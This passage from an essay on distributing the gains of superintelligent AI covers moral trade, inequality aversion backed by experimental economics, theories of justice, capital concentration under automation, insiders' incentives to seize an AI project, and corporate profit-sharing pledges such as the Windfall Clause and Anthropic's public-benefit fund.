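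Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which they could handle with occasional checks or a deposit he loses if he cheats. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, and no contract can guarantee that. Paying people to stop doing something also gives others a reason to start. Someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would withdraw their offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good.

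Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to remove many of these obstacles by making contracts impossible to break and by finding deals that people would have missed. Unbreakable contracts would solve the problem of cheating. It is harder to tell whether Paul would have stopped anyway, though an AI that could predict his behaviour well might answer that better than he could.

### How good a future could trade produce?

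*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calls a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one we could feasibly reach, and near-best if it has at least 90%. Value here means value according to the correct moral view. Readers who doubt there is one can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect most people to converge on that view, even with superintelligent advisers. They place most of their hope in a minority who hold it and can trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, and a few want to create as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get a future close to the best they can imagine. People could also trade because they differ in how soon they want things or how much risk they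 will accept.

The galaxy deal works because the majority can have enough. If everyone has linear values of different kinds, trade adds little, and the outcome depends mainly on what each group started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if 1 person in *N* is altruistic, altruists might make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear values. So if 1% of everyone were altruistic, altruists would be about a tenth of the people with such values. Even if they all agreed on the correct view and held a tenth of all resources, they would have far less than the half that a mostly great future needs.

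Threats could make trade do more harm than good. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. If he agrees, he has fewer resources left for what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. As in Cederborg's objection to the parliament, a few such cases could cancel most of the good everyone else does, if harm takes far fewer resources to produce than good does.

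Moorhouse and MacAskill set out how the prospects for a mostly great future depend on the correct moral view:

| On the correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Goods have a ceiling and can't make up for bads | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
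| Value has no ceiling | Unlikely, unless other views can share the same resources | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

They conclude that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, and that we should give people with easily satisfied views what they want, because doing so would take few resources. But they say they have not studied threats in depth. Few people publish on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

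Concentrated power would also undermine the plan, since a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who holds the correct view. A majority could do similar damage by banning things only a minority values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have made illegal. A hedonist could argue that these laws ban the best experiences money can buy.

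People's demands would also depend on when they bargained. Many would settle for comfort and security now, because they most want more of those, but once they had both, they would bargain for a share of the galaxies.

MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in this essay have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

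### Dividing resources or merging preferences

An AI could give each person a share of the world's resources and enforce the trades they make, instead of maximising one group function. In the two-region example, an AI maximising the group function would give Ana the near region and Ben the far one for any weight on Ben between 1/9 and 9. Ana and Ben would agree to the same split through trade if they each started with half of each region.

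The methods give different results when Ana and Ben have identical selfish values. If the AI puts even slightly more weight on Ben, both regions add more to the sum when he owns them, so he gets everything. An equal division gives each of them half. Dividing land or energy equally also doesn't require anyone to compare utilities. But people still have to agree on the shares, and Carol, who wanted weight in proportion to present influence, would also want to keep her fortune.

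Division works less well when people care about what happens in regions they don't own. Suppose Ben plans to mistreat digital minds in his region, which would raise his utility by 0.01 and lower Ana's by 0.3. Maximizing a group utility function with equal weights would rule this out. If Ben has a right to do as he likes there, Ana has to compensate him for giving up the plan, which gives others a reason to make similar plans. A rule against cruelty would protect her, but the people who share the world would have to agree on it.

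Yudkowsky had a different reason for not starting with separate individual wishes. Programmers would have to write the rules for how individuals affect one another, and any mistake would be permanent because no collective procedure would exist to replace those rules. A collective procedure could decide to leave everything to individuals, but he called that change a "one-way hatch" because it couldn't be reversed.

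The programmers would also have to decide permanently who counts as an individual, whereas if they started with a collective procedure, people could later choose to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else. Yudkowsky suspected that almost everyone would want to prevent this, but in a purely individual system their wishes would count only if the baby's own extrapolated wishes took them into account.

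His argument is strong against rules that nobody can change. People could add a procedure for amending the rules, but they would then have to decide how much each person's vote counted, which brings back the problem of weights. Starting with a collective procedure is also risky, because the majority might never give individuals the freedom they want. Yudkowsky accepted that he might end up in the minority who regretted this.

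Perhaps the best arrangement is a collective procedure that sets the shares, bans threats and otherwise lets people trade. But Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

### Enlarging the total or one's own share

Someone with linear values and a small share has a reason to seek more power. If Ana's group controls 1% of all resources, raising its share to 2% helps her cause as much as doubling the resources of the universe. But if 100 groups of equal size all compete for a larger share, their shares stay the same and they waste the effort. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each group gains by competing whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none did.

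The 2026 essay *Considerations for growing the pie* gives five reasons why people with a cause should often try to enlarge the total anyway. The first is that in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who reasons as you do, your choice is evidence of theirs, so you may do better to cooperate even if you expect nothing in return. The clearest case is an exact copy of yourself, who will probably do whatever you do. The essay extends this argument to aliens in other universes. Its author doesn't know how strong the argument is, but thinks it might be very strong.

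The second, practical reason is that a group working for something most people consider good can get help and approval more easily. The essay also argues that other people's considered values deserve some weight in their own right, and that you or your friends might be wrong about what to do with more power.

The remaining reason comes from an example by Moorhouse and MacAskill. If people with different starting points would never agree, however long they reflected, someone who increased their own power a hundredfold might raise the value of the future to a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. If many people would come to agree, the future is worth far more from the start, and a person might do more good by making humanity slightly more likely to survive. If that future would have 10% of its possible value, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds as much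 value as the hundredfold increase in power. This comparison depends on guesses about what one person can achieve, and on counting a completely successful future as equally valuable in both cases.

The essay says people may have to claim some of the pie and should at least respond in kind to others. "Growing the pie" also includes improving how people deliberate and preventing a small group from taking over. Most of the objections are weaker if someone seeks power to carry out a fair compromise between everyone's values.

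One reader replied that the biggest winners are often people who tell everyone else to grow the pie while preparing to take it for themselves. The founder of an AI company might recruit engineers to build something open for all humanity, then close it once they had done the work. The reader wanted more ways to prevent this. Free software licences stop a project's leader from shutting out the developers, and cooperatives stop an owner from dismissing the early staff and keeping all the later profits. Both depend on courts to enforce them, and whoever controls a very powerful AI might be able to ignore a court.

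## Is a gain for everyone enough if the gains are unequal?

A founder who shuts out the early staff and keeps the later profits may still leave them richer than before. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold 10 units of resources, and an AI could raise Ana to 12 and Ben to 30. Economists have run experiments on the psychology that partly determines whether Ana would accept this. Those experiments can't settle whether she ought to accept it, because that is a question about justice.

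### When more resources leave someone worse off

A Pareto improvement depends on people's own preferences, and Ana may care about Ben's holding as well as hers. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a simple formula for such preferences. If Ana has *x₁* and Ben has more, *x₂*, her utility is

*U₁ = x₁ − α(x₂ − x₁)*

Here *α* is the utility she loses for each unit she has less than Ben. If she has more than Ben, she instead loses *β* for each unit of her lead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is no larger than *α*. They also assume that it is below 1, because someone with a *β* of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

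With 10 units each, Ana and Ben both have a utility of 10. If Ana gets 12 units and Ben gets 30, her utility is 12 − 18*α*, which is below 10 whenever *α* exceeds 1/9. His is 30 − 18*β*, which is above 10 for any *β* below 1. So if Ana's *α* exceeds 1/9, the change gives both of them more resources but is not a Pareto improvement.

To match the results of earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an *α* of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. If so, 70% of people in Ana's position would lose. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 145 later estimates into an average of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. But the median raw estimate was only 0.12, barely above 1/9, and 57 were zero or negative. Many of these estimates summarise a whole group of participants, so they don't show what share of people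 would lose.

The formula also challenges Drexler's argument that a thousandfold pie makes unequal shares acceptable. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold half of a pie of size 1, and either can refuse a proposed division, in which case both keep what they have. A short calculation from the formula gives the smallest share of the larger pie that Ana would accept:

| Growth of the pie | If she ignores Ben's share (*α* = 0) | With the average *α* of 0.467 |
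|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 41% |
| 10 times | 5% | 27% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | 24% |

Growth helps much less in the last column because it widens the gap as well as increasing Ana's holding. She would turn down a tenth of a pie 1,000 times as large as today's, even though that share is 200 times what she has now. That is hard to believe, and experiments with large sums give some reason to doubt it.

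### What people turn down

Much of the evidence for inequality aversion comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an inequality-averse responder rejects any share below *α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is a third when *α* is 1.

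Across 875 observations in the studies that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 71% of offers gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Responders often rejected low offers, but they may have been punishing a greedy proposer rather than objecting to the unequal result. Consistent with this, Nunnari and Pozzi found higher values of *α* (aversion to having less than others) in games between players than in tasks where one person simply chose between divisions. People might therefore resent an unequal future more if a company had seized the largest share than if nobody had intended the result.

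Larger sums make people more willing to accept a small share. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), Lisa Cameron offered players in Indonesia up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers offered about the same share as before, which left few low offers to study. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in Northeast India and nudged proposers towards low offers. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a summary published in 2015, responders rejected only one offer in 24 at the highest stakes, which were worth about a year's income.

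Societies also differ in how often people reject low offers. Henrich and Henrich (*Fairness Without Punishment*) ran the game in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where most people accepted even an offer of zero.

People may also accept a share because they can't improve it. In another game that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine sellers make offers to one buyer, who can take only the best. After five or six rounds, the buyer was getting all the gains. Fehr and Schmidt argue that this happens because no single seller can prevent an unequal result, so even a seller who hates inequality tries to win the sale. Someone facing a very powerful AI would often be in the same position. If Ana's *α* is 0.5 and she can't stop Ben from getting 30, she will take 12 rather than 10, but her utility still falls from 10, when they were equal, to 3.

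Acceptance doesn't guarantee goodwill either. Stringhi's *Guilt and Fairness* (2026) studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the proceeds. When the first player started with twice as much money, the second player's rate of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%.

These results suggest that most people would accept a life-changing gain even if someone else gained far more. But the experiments last minutes, so they can't show whether people would still be content after living with the gap for decades.

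### Income, holidays and beaches

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one hypothetical question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. When asked about weeks of holiday instead, far fewer gave up time off to have more than others.

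Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that people who chose $50,000 have an *α* above 0.5, since they gave up $50,000 to avoid being $100,000 behind. That is higher than most of the estimates Nunnari and Pozzi collected, perhaps because the incomes were imaginary and people gave up no real money.

Francisco Alpizar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman asked students in Costa Rica similar questions in 2005. The students' answers confirmed that people care more about relative position for some things than for others, but the contrast was less sharp. They cared somewhat about how their holidays compared with other people's, and also about the absolute quality of cars and houses.

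Even someone who isn't envious can have a reason to want a high relative income. The house with the best view in town is a positional good, and the person who can pay most will usually get it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after advanced AI by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), quadrillionaires bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If Ana used to visit that beach and can no longer afford to, she has lost something even though her income has risen. A perfect copy, which an AI could offer her, would be enough if she wants sand and sunshine but not if she wants the place where she grew up.

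### When is a rival's larger gain a danger?

Governments have a further reason to compare gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a partner who gains more from an agreement may later be a stronger enemy. He described a state's utility as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff is larger, which has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If *k* were above 1/9, a state offered 12 while its rival got 30 would rather both stayed at 10. Grieco thought *k* was higher between old enemies than between allies, but never zero.

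Robert Powell replied in 1991 that even states that cared only about their own holdings could behave this way if a lead could be turned into a successful attack. In a simpler case than his, a state with more than twice its rival's resources is sure to win a war, and the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. With 30 units against 12, Ben's country would get more by attacking if the war destroyed less than 2/7 (about 29%) of the combined 42. Ana's country should then refuse the agreement and keep both countries at 10, because accepting would lead to its defeat. If war would destroy half of everything, Ben's country would gain nothing by attacking, and Ana's could safely accept.

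In the same year, Duncan Snidal pointed out that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. If there are twenty, a country that refuses a good agreement stays level with one partner but falls behind others that accept similar agreements. His point is less reassuring if only two countries can build the most powerful AI.

Drexler claims that defences could keep a weaker party safe. With such defences, a government might still resent a rival's lead, but it would have much less reason to fear it.

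### Is it envy, and does envy count?

If Ana objects to Ben's 30 units, many people would call her envious. In four studies reported in *It's not fair*, participants read about an invented alien species that disliked unequal divisions. When the aliens disliked only having less than others, participants attributed this to envy. Participants were more willing to see a concern for fairness when the aliens disliked having more.

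Harsanyi excluded envy from the utilities he added up. If an AI follows him and ignores how much Ana minds being behind, the move from 10 each to 12 and 30 becomes a Pareto improvement again. But her objection may not be envy. She may think that the man who gets 30 took credit for other people's work, or that he will use his wealth to control her. The philosopher John Rawls also thought envy could be excusable when inequality is great enough to damage people's self-respect.

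### Equality, priority and the worst off

Suppose a disaster would reduce Ana from 12 to 11 and Ben from 30 to 11. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that this would be better in one respect, even though it is worse for both. In the 1990s, Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection and asked how an outcome could be better in any way if nobody benefits.

Egalitarians usually reply that being better in one respect doesn't make the disaster good overall. Larry Temkin also questioned the assumption that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. For example, many people think it is bad if the cruellest people have the happiest lives, even if making those lives worse would help nobody.

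The objection applies to an AI only if the AI gives equality enough weight. Suppose the AI maximises the total minus *λ* times the gap between Ana and Ben. The original outcome scores 42 − 18*λ* and the disaster scores 22, so the AI would cause the disaster if *λ* were above 10/9. If *λ* is below 1, the AI never reduces Ben's holding unless somebody else gains, because each unit he loses lowers the total by 1 and the penalty by less than 1.

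Parfit suggested an alternative, now known as prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian doesn't care about the gap between Ana and Ben as such, and so doesn't think levelling down is better in any respect. One version adds up the square roots of people's levels of well-being. This differs from diminishing utility because a prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off even after measuring their well-being correctly.

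Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It applies to a society's main institutions, after they have secured equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and Rawls measured advantage by things such as income and power instead of by utility. If we set those details aside and treat the numbers as whatever each view measures, we can compare the views in a case where a third division is possible:

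| Ana and Ben | Total | Lower of the two | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 12 and 30 | **42** | 12 | **8.9** |
| 15 and 20 | 35 | **15** | 8.3 |

Both approaches rank 12 and 30 above 10 and 10. But the difference principle requires 15 and 20, because Ana could have 15 instead of 12, so on this view a gain for everyone is not enough. The square-root version of prioritarianism favors 12 and 30 because Ben gets so much more. With the function −1/*x*, the two divisions tie, and versions that give even more priority to the worse off favor 15 and 20. An AI's designers who adopt prioritarianism must therefore still decide how much extra weight to give the worse off.

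Other philosophers object more to the power a gap can bring than to the gap itself. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that equality is mainly about whether people can deal with one another as equals, not whether they have the same amount. If Ben's 30 units let him buy the land under Ana's house or pay for the campaigns of the politicians who govern her, her two extra units may not be worth having. If strong laws prevent him from using his wealth this way, the same gap may be harmless. An AI can't tell from the numbers in the table whether the gap gives Ben this kind of power.

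### Better off than what?

Whether everyone gains also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Drexler compares the future with the current state of the world, and his definition requires only that "(almost) everyone" be better off. Suppose ordinary economic growth would have raised Ana and Ben to 15 each without the AI. At 12, Ana has 2 more than today but 3 less than she would have had. If Ana and Ben each had a claim to half of everything the AI adds, each would end up with 21, so Ana is 9 short.

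None of these baselines is obviously right. Today's world is the easiest to observe, but it guarantees Ana very little if growth would have helped her anyway. The world without the AI is a better test of whether the AI helps or harms her, but someone has to estimate what that world would have been like. If the alternative was a war between rival projects, almost any division would count as a gain, so those who control the AI have a reason to describe the alternative as bleakly as possible. One commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* expected that such an AI would in practice leave nobody worse off. The commenter would not make this a requirement, however, because it would tie the AI's behaviour too closely to the status quo.

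Philosophers have had a similar argument about property. Nozick held that someone may claim unowned land if this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed unowned. G. A. Cohen objected that this baseline is too low. Suppose Ben fences a common field and pays Ana slightly more to work on it than she used to earn from it. She is no worse off, but she could have fenced it herself, or they could have run it together and shared the proceeds. Ana could raise the same objection to an AI whose builders claim the galaxies and pay everyone a pension. Her claim to an equal share is strongest for resources that nobody made, and weaker for whatever the builders contributed.

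### Does an equality term lead to a choice that everyone rejects?

Mennen opposed a separate term for equality partly because he thought people value equality only out of a dislike of risk, which their utility functions already reflect.

An AI with such a term can make a choice that everyone rejects, as he warned. Suppose an AI can give Ana and Ben a utility of 4 each, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 4.5, so both prefer it. An AI that adds the square roots of their final utilities scores the toss at √9 + √0 = 3, whichever way the coin lands. It scores the equal outcome at √4 + √4 = 4, so it chooses the equal outcome, which both like less.

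The AI could instead take the square roots of their expected utilities. The toss would then score about 4.24 and win, as Ana and Ben would want. But the AI would value the toss above either of its possible results, like the group that wanted to keep tossing a coin for the kidney.

An egalitarian can reply that one person is certain to end up with nothing. Ana and Ben both prefer the toss only because neither knows who that will be. In 2013 Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued that we should choose as we would with full information when we can already tell what that choice would be. An egalitarian would choose 4 each if she knew the coin would favour Ana, and also if she knew it would favour Ben, so she can tell what she would choose without seeing the coin. This is a serious reply, but it means overruling two people who understand the risk and want to take it.

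The conflict is also smaller when there are many decisions. Over 100 independent tosses, Ana and Ben would each expect 450 in total, give or take about 45, compared with 400 from always taking the equal outcome. If the AI took square roots of these totals, it would choose the tosses, as Ana and Ben would. It would go against them only if it judged every toss separately, or if a single toss could decide most of someone's life.

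People's own dislike of inequality can also lead an AI to choose equal shares. If the 9, 4 and 0 are units of resources instead of utilities, and Ana and Ben both have Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, the toss is worth 4.5 − 4.5(*α* + *β*) to each of them. They prefer 4 each if *α* + *β* is above 1/9. With Nunnari and Pozzi's averages of 0.467 for *α* and 0.331 for *β*, the toss is worth only about 0.9. An AI that added their utilities would then choose 4 each because Ana and Ben wanted it. Mennen's argument therefore counts against equality that the designers impose, but not against equality that people want for themselves.

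### Would large unequal gains last?

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their essay, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Machines have needed workers to run them, so as the rich accumulated machines, each new machine earned less and wages rose. If AI and robots could do all work, this correction would disappear, and nearly all income would go to people who own capital.

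The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that full automation could raise the income figure to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so without redistribution many people might not share in the gains at all.

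If the rich also save more or earn more on their investments, the gap keeps growing. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and both gain every year, but one fortune grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%. After a century, the poorer family is about 2,200 times as rich as it was, but the richer family has more than six times as much as the poorer one, and after two centuries it has 39 times as much.

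The same process could divide countries. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and giving underused workers more productive work. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this catch-up, leaving countries' incomes per person roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht criticised Trammell and Patel's essay, focusing on its claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global, progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. He complained that the debate conflated several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The first question matters most. Trammell and Patel themselves say that workers' share of income could rise if some important goods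 still required human labour.

Even if they are right about income, consumption may be less unequal than wealth, because in their account the families that end up owning almost everything are those that save almost everything. Someone who cares mainly about how people live might tolerate this inequality, especially if the poorest also became rich, but someone who worries about domination would not, because unspent wealth still gives its owners power.

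Trammell and Patel think redistribution could be easier than it is today, since a government would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They also reject the argument that ordinary people will lose political power once nobody needs their labour. They say power can also come from the ability to destroy, and dangerous technology may spread widely. With some imagination, a society might keep enough of this power in ordinary people's hands for them to demand a say in its laws. This would be a frightening way to protect democracy, because one person misusing that power could kill many others.

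A more practical problem with a capital tax is that investors can move their money to countries with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and owners put all new investment abroad, it takes about a decade before twice as much of it is in the low-tax country. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. Governments could agree on a common tax and punish countries that refused to join. But a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel have a tenuous hope that AI could detect cheating quickly and commit governments in advance to punishing it.

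## Would those who control the AI agree to share?

A tax on capital works only if governments can make the owners pay. CEV faces a similar problem earlier, because its builders would have to make the AI follow everyone's wishes when they could make it follow their own instead. Yudkowsky hoped a fair enough plan would give nobody a reason to contest it. One of his aims in 2004 was to "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure the AI starts with.

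### Advice with the names deleted

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, and asks a bystander whether the programmers should listen to him. The bystander may recommend any policy, but Yudkowsky will delete her own name from the advice before he reads it. She can't claim the world for herself and has no reason to want Dennis to have it, so her best advice is to ignore all such claims.

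He then tests the idea on a hard case, in which members of al-Qaeda are clever enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They might do better to tell him to consult a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They should then follow the same advice themselves. They can still hope that everyone would embrace Islam after enough reflection, because nobody has computed the result yet.

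Yudkowsky said he got his own rule by asking what such people would advise him to do, but he didn't claim it would end all conflict. He set aside projects run by people like Dennis, and projects too reckless to worry about their own errors, and asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He didn't know, but thought they could agree not to care as long as none of them knew either.

Deleting names doesn't rule out favouritism, because a general rule can favour someone without naming her. Carol, who is rich, can for example recommend weighting people's preferences by their present influence. The argument also assumes the person with the machine wants advice. Dennis needs the bystander's approval only if he has to persuade somebody else to give him control.

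### Paying people not to fight

The commenter on Arbital who listed the rival weighting rules accepted the aim of avoiding conflict, but thought equal weights were a poor way to achieve it because they would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. For example, if 10,000 people now make most of the important decisions about AI, equal weights would give them together about 1/800,000 of the total influence. The commenter thought it more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect.

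A simple game shows how many resources this would take. Suppose a small group of insiders is finishing an AI that will produce 100 units of resources if they launch it peacefully. They can support the launch or try to seize the AI. An attempt has a 20% chance of giving them all 100 units, and a failed attempt wrecks the project and leaves everyone with 0. Utility is linear in resources, and the insiders are so few that equal weights would give them almost nothing.

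| Terms | What the insiders do | Insiders expect | Everyone else expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Try to seize the machine | 20 | 0 |
| 21 units for the insiders | Support the launch | 21 | 79 |

Everyone else does far better by giving the insiders the 21 units they demand than by refusing. Some of those units might be a fair reward for building the machine, but the insiders could demand just as many if they had only stolen the passwords. Giving in also gives other people a reason to get into a position to control the next machine.

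The deal can also fail because people outside the project might be able to shut it down, and might prefer that to giving in to what they regard as extortion. Agreement would be harder still with several groups of insiders. If six companies each believed they had a 20% chance of taking everything, each would demand 20 of the 100 units available, for a total of 120.

The answer depends largely on whether powerful people can seize the AI or only stop it. Someone who can only stop it would compare her share with what she has today. If the AI multiplies the world's resources by 1,000, an equal share is 1,000 times today's average holding, or very roughly $50 million. Anyone who now has less than that would be better off, including nearly every researcher and regulator, though not the richest investors. Most of these people would gain nothing by blocking an equal split, unless they care mainly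 about staying ahead of others. But someone who can seize the AI would compare her share with a chance at taking everything, and that chance becomes more valuable as total resources grow.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if cautious builders are already ahead and nobody can take the machine from them. He doubted that reckless people could seize anything worth having, because he expected that if terrorists without the necessary technical skill launched a superintelligence, it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. That is a good reason not to race to build one, but a thief who takes over a machine that already follows instructions doesn't need the skill to build it.

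The commenter has to assume that researchers, investors and regulators could do serious damage by withdrawing their support. As groups they probably could, at least early on, when the project still needs their work, money and permission. But few of them could ever seize the project. By the time the AI is finished, only a handful of people may have the power to defect, in which case offering everyone else a share to keep their support would achieve little.

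### Promises to share profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Their illustrative schedule has brackets, like an income tax. The company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

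Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% on the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20% on the remaining $1 trillion ($200 billion). The table compares this with a smaller and a larger profit.

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% |
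| $50 trillion | $21.8 trillion | 44% |

The promise costs a company very little when it signs, because the large payments are due only if it becomes far richer than any company today. This should make companies more willing to agree. But the clause binds only companies that sign it, and to be effective, the contract must give somebody outside the company the right to sue and prevent the company from moving its profits to a related business that never signed.

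In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this system with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

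The Foundation does better under the new arrangement than under the cap if the company has less to distribute. Suppose, to simplify, that investors' limits had added up to $1 trillion. If the company had $1 trillion to distribute, the Foundation would have received nothing under the cap, while its 26% stake would now give it $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion now (ignoring the extra shares). It would receive the same amount under both arrangements at about $1.35 trillion. So the Foundation would have gained the most from the cap in the kind of future that Drexler describes, but OpenAI removed the cap before that future arrived.

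OpenAI couldn't make the change entirely alone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed it and obtained commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control. Their review didn't preserve the cap, however. The Foundation owns its present stake, which should make the stake harder to take away, but the company can dilute it by issuing new shares.

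### Shares for the public

Several AI companies and politicians have since proposed sharing ownership more widely. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the company tripled in value, the fund could reach 13% with steps of 50% of the original baseline, or 9% with compounding steps. Like the Windfall Clause, this plan could share a larger fraction if the company became richer, but the board would decide whether to make each increase.

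The fund might support charities or send money directly to particular groups, perhaps including workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic puts the total, including earlier pledges by founders and employees, at about a fifth of its stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported.

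Who controls the fund matters as much as its size. Anthropic will own all of it, so moving shares there does not transfer them to anyone else. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company affects. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), an independent trust elects four of the seven directors, and a special share gives the founders a majority of the votes for the other three. The trust may restrain investors who want more profit, but the fund's beneficiaries have no vote.

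Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that companies give shares directly to the public. He said he would give "every kid in America" a share in his company, SpaceX. The shares would cost about $11 billion at that day's price. Owning a share outright would be more secure for a child than having a claim on a company's fund, but Musk made the pledge in a few social media posts and did not explain how he would carry it out.

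Others want the government to own the shares. In June 2026 President Trump said it might take stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly discussed donating 1% to 5% of its equity to a public wealth fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants six large companies to give 5% each, worth about $800 billion in all. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, object that his fund would run down and that even $1.4 trillion over ten years would not close the US budget gap. They favour a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends from its investment returns. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a 50% stake, worth about $7 trillion. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) criticises the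 proposal as a bad fit for technology companies.

| Plan | Who would be bound | To what | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, if stockholders approve | 5% of its shares, and possibly more | The company owns the fund |
| Musk's pledge | Nobody yet, beyond Musk's word | One SpaceX share for each American child | Musk could change his mind before the transfer |
| Altman's plan | Six companies, if they agree | 5% of each company | Companies could refuse, and the fund would run down |
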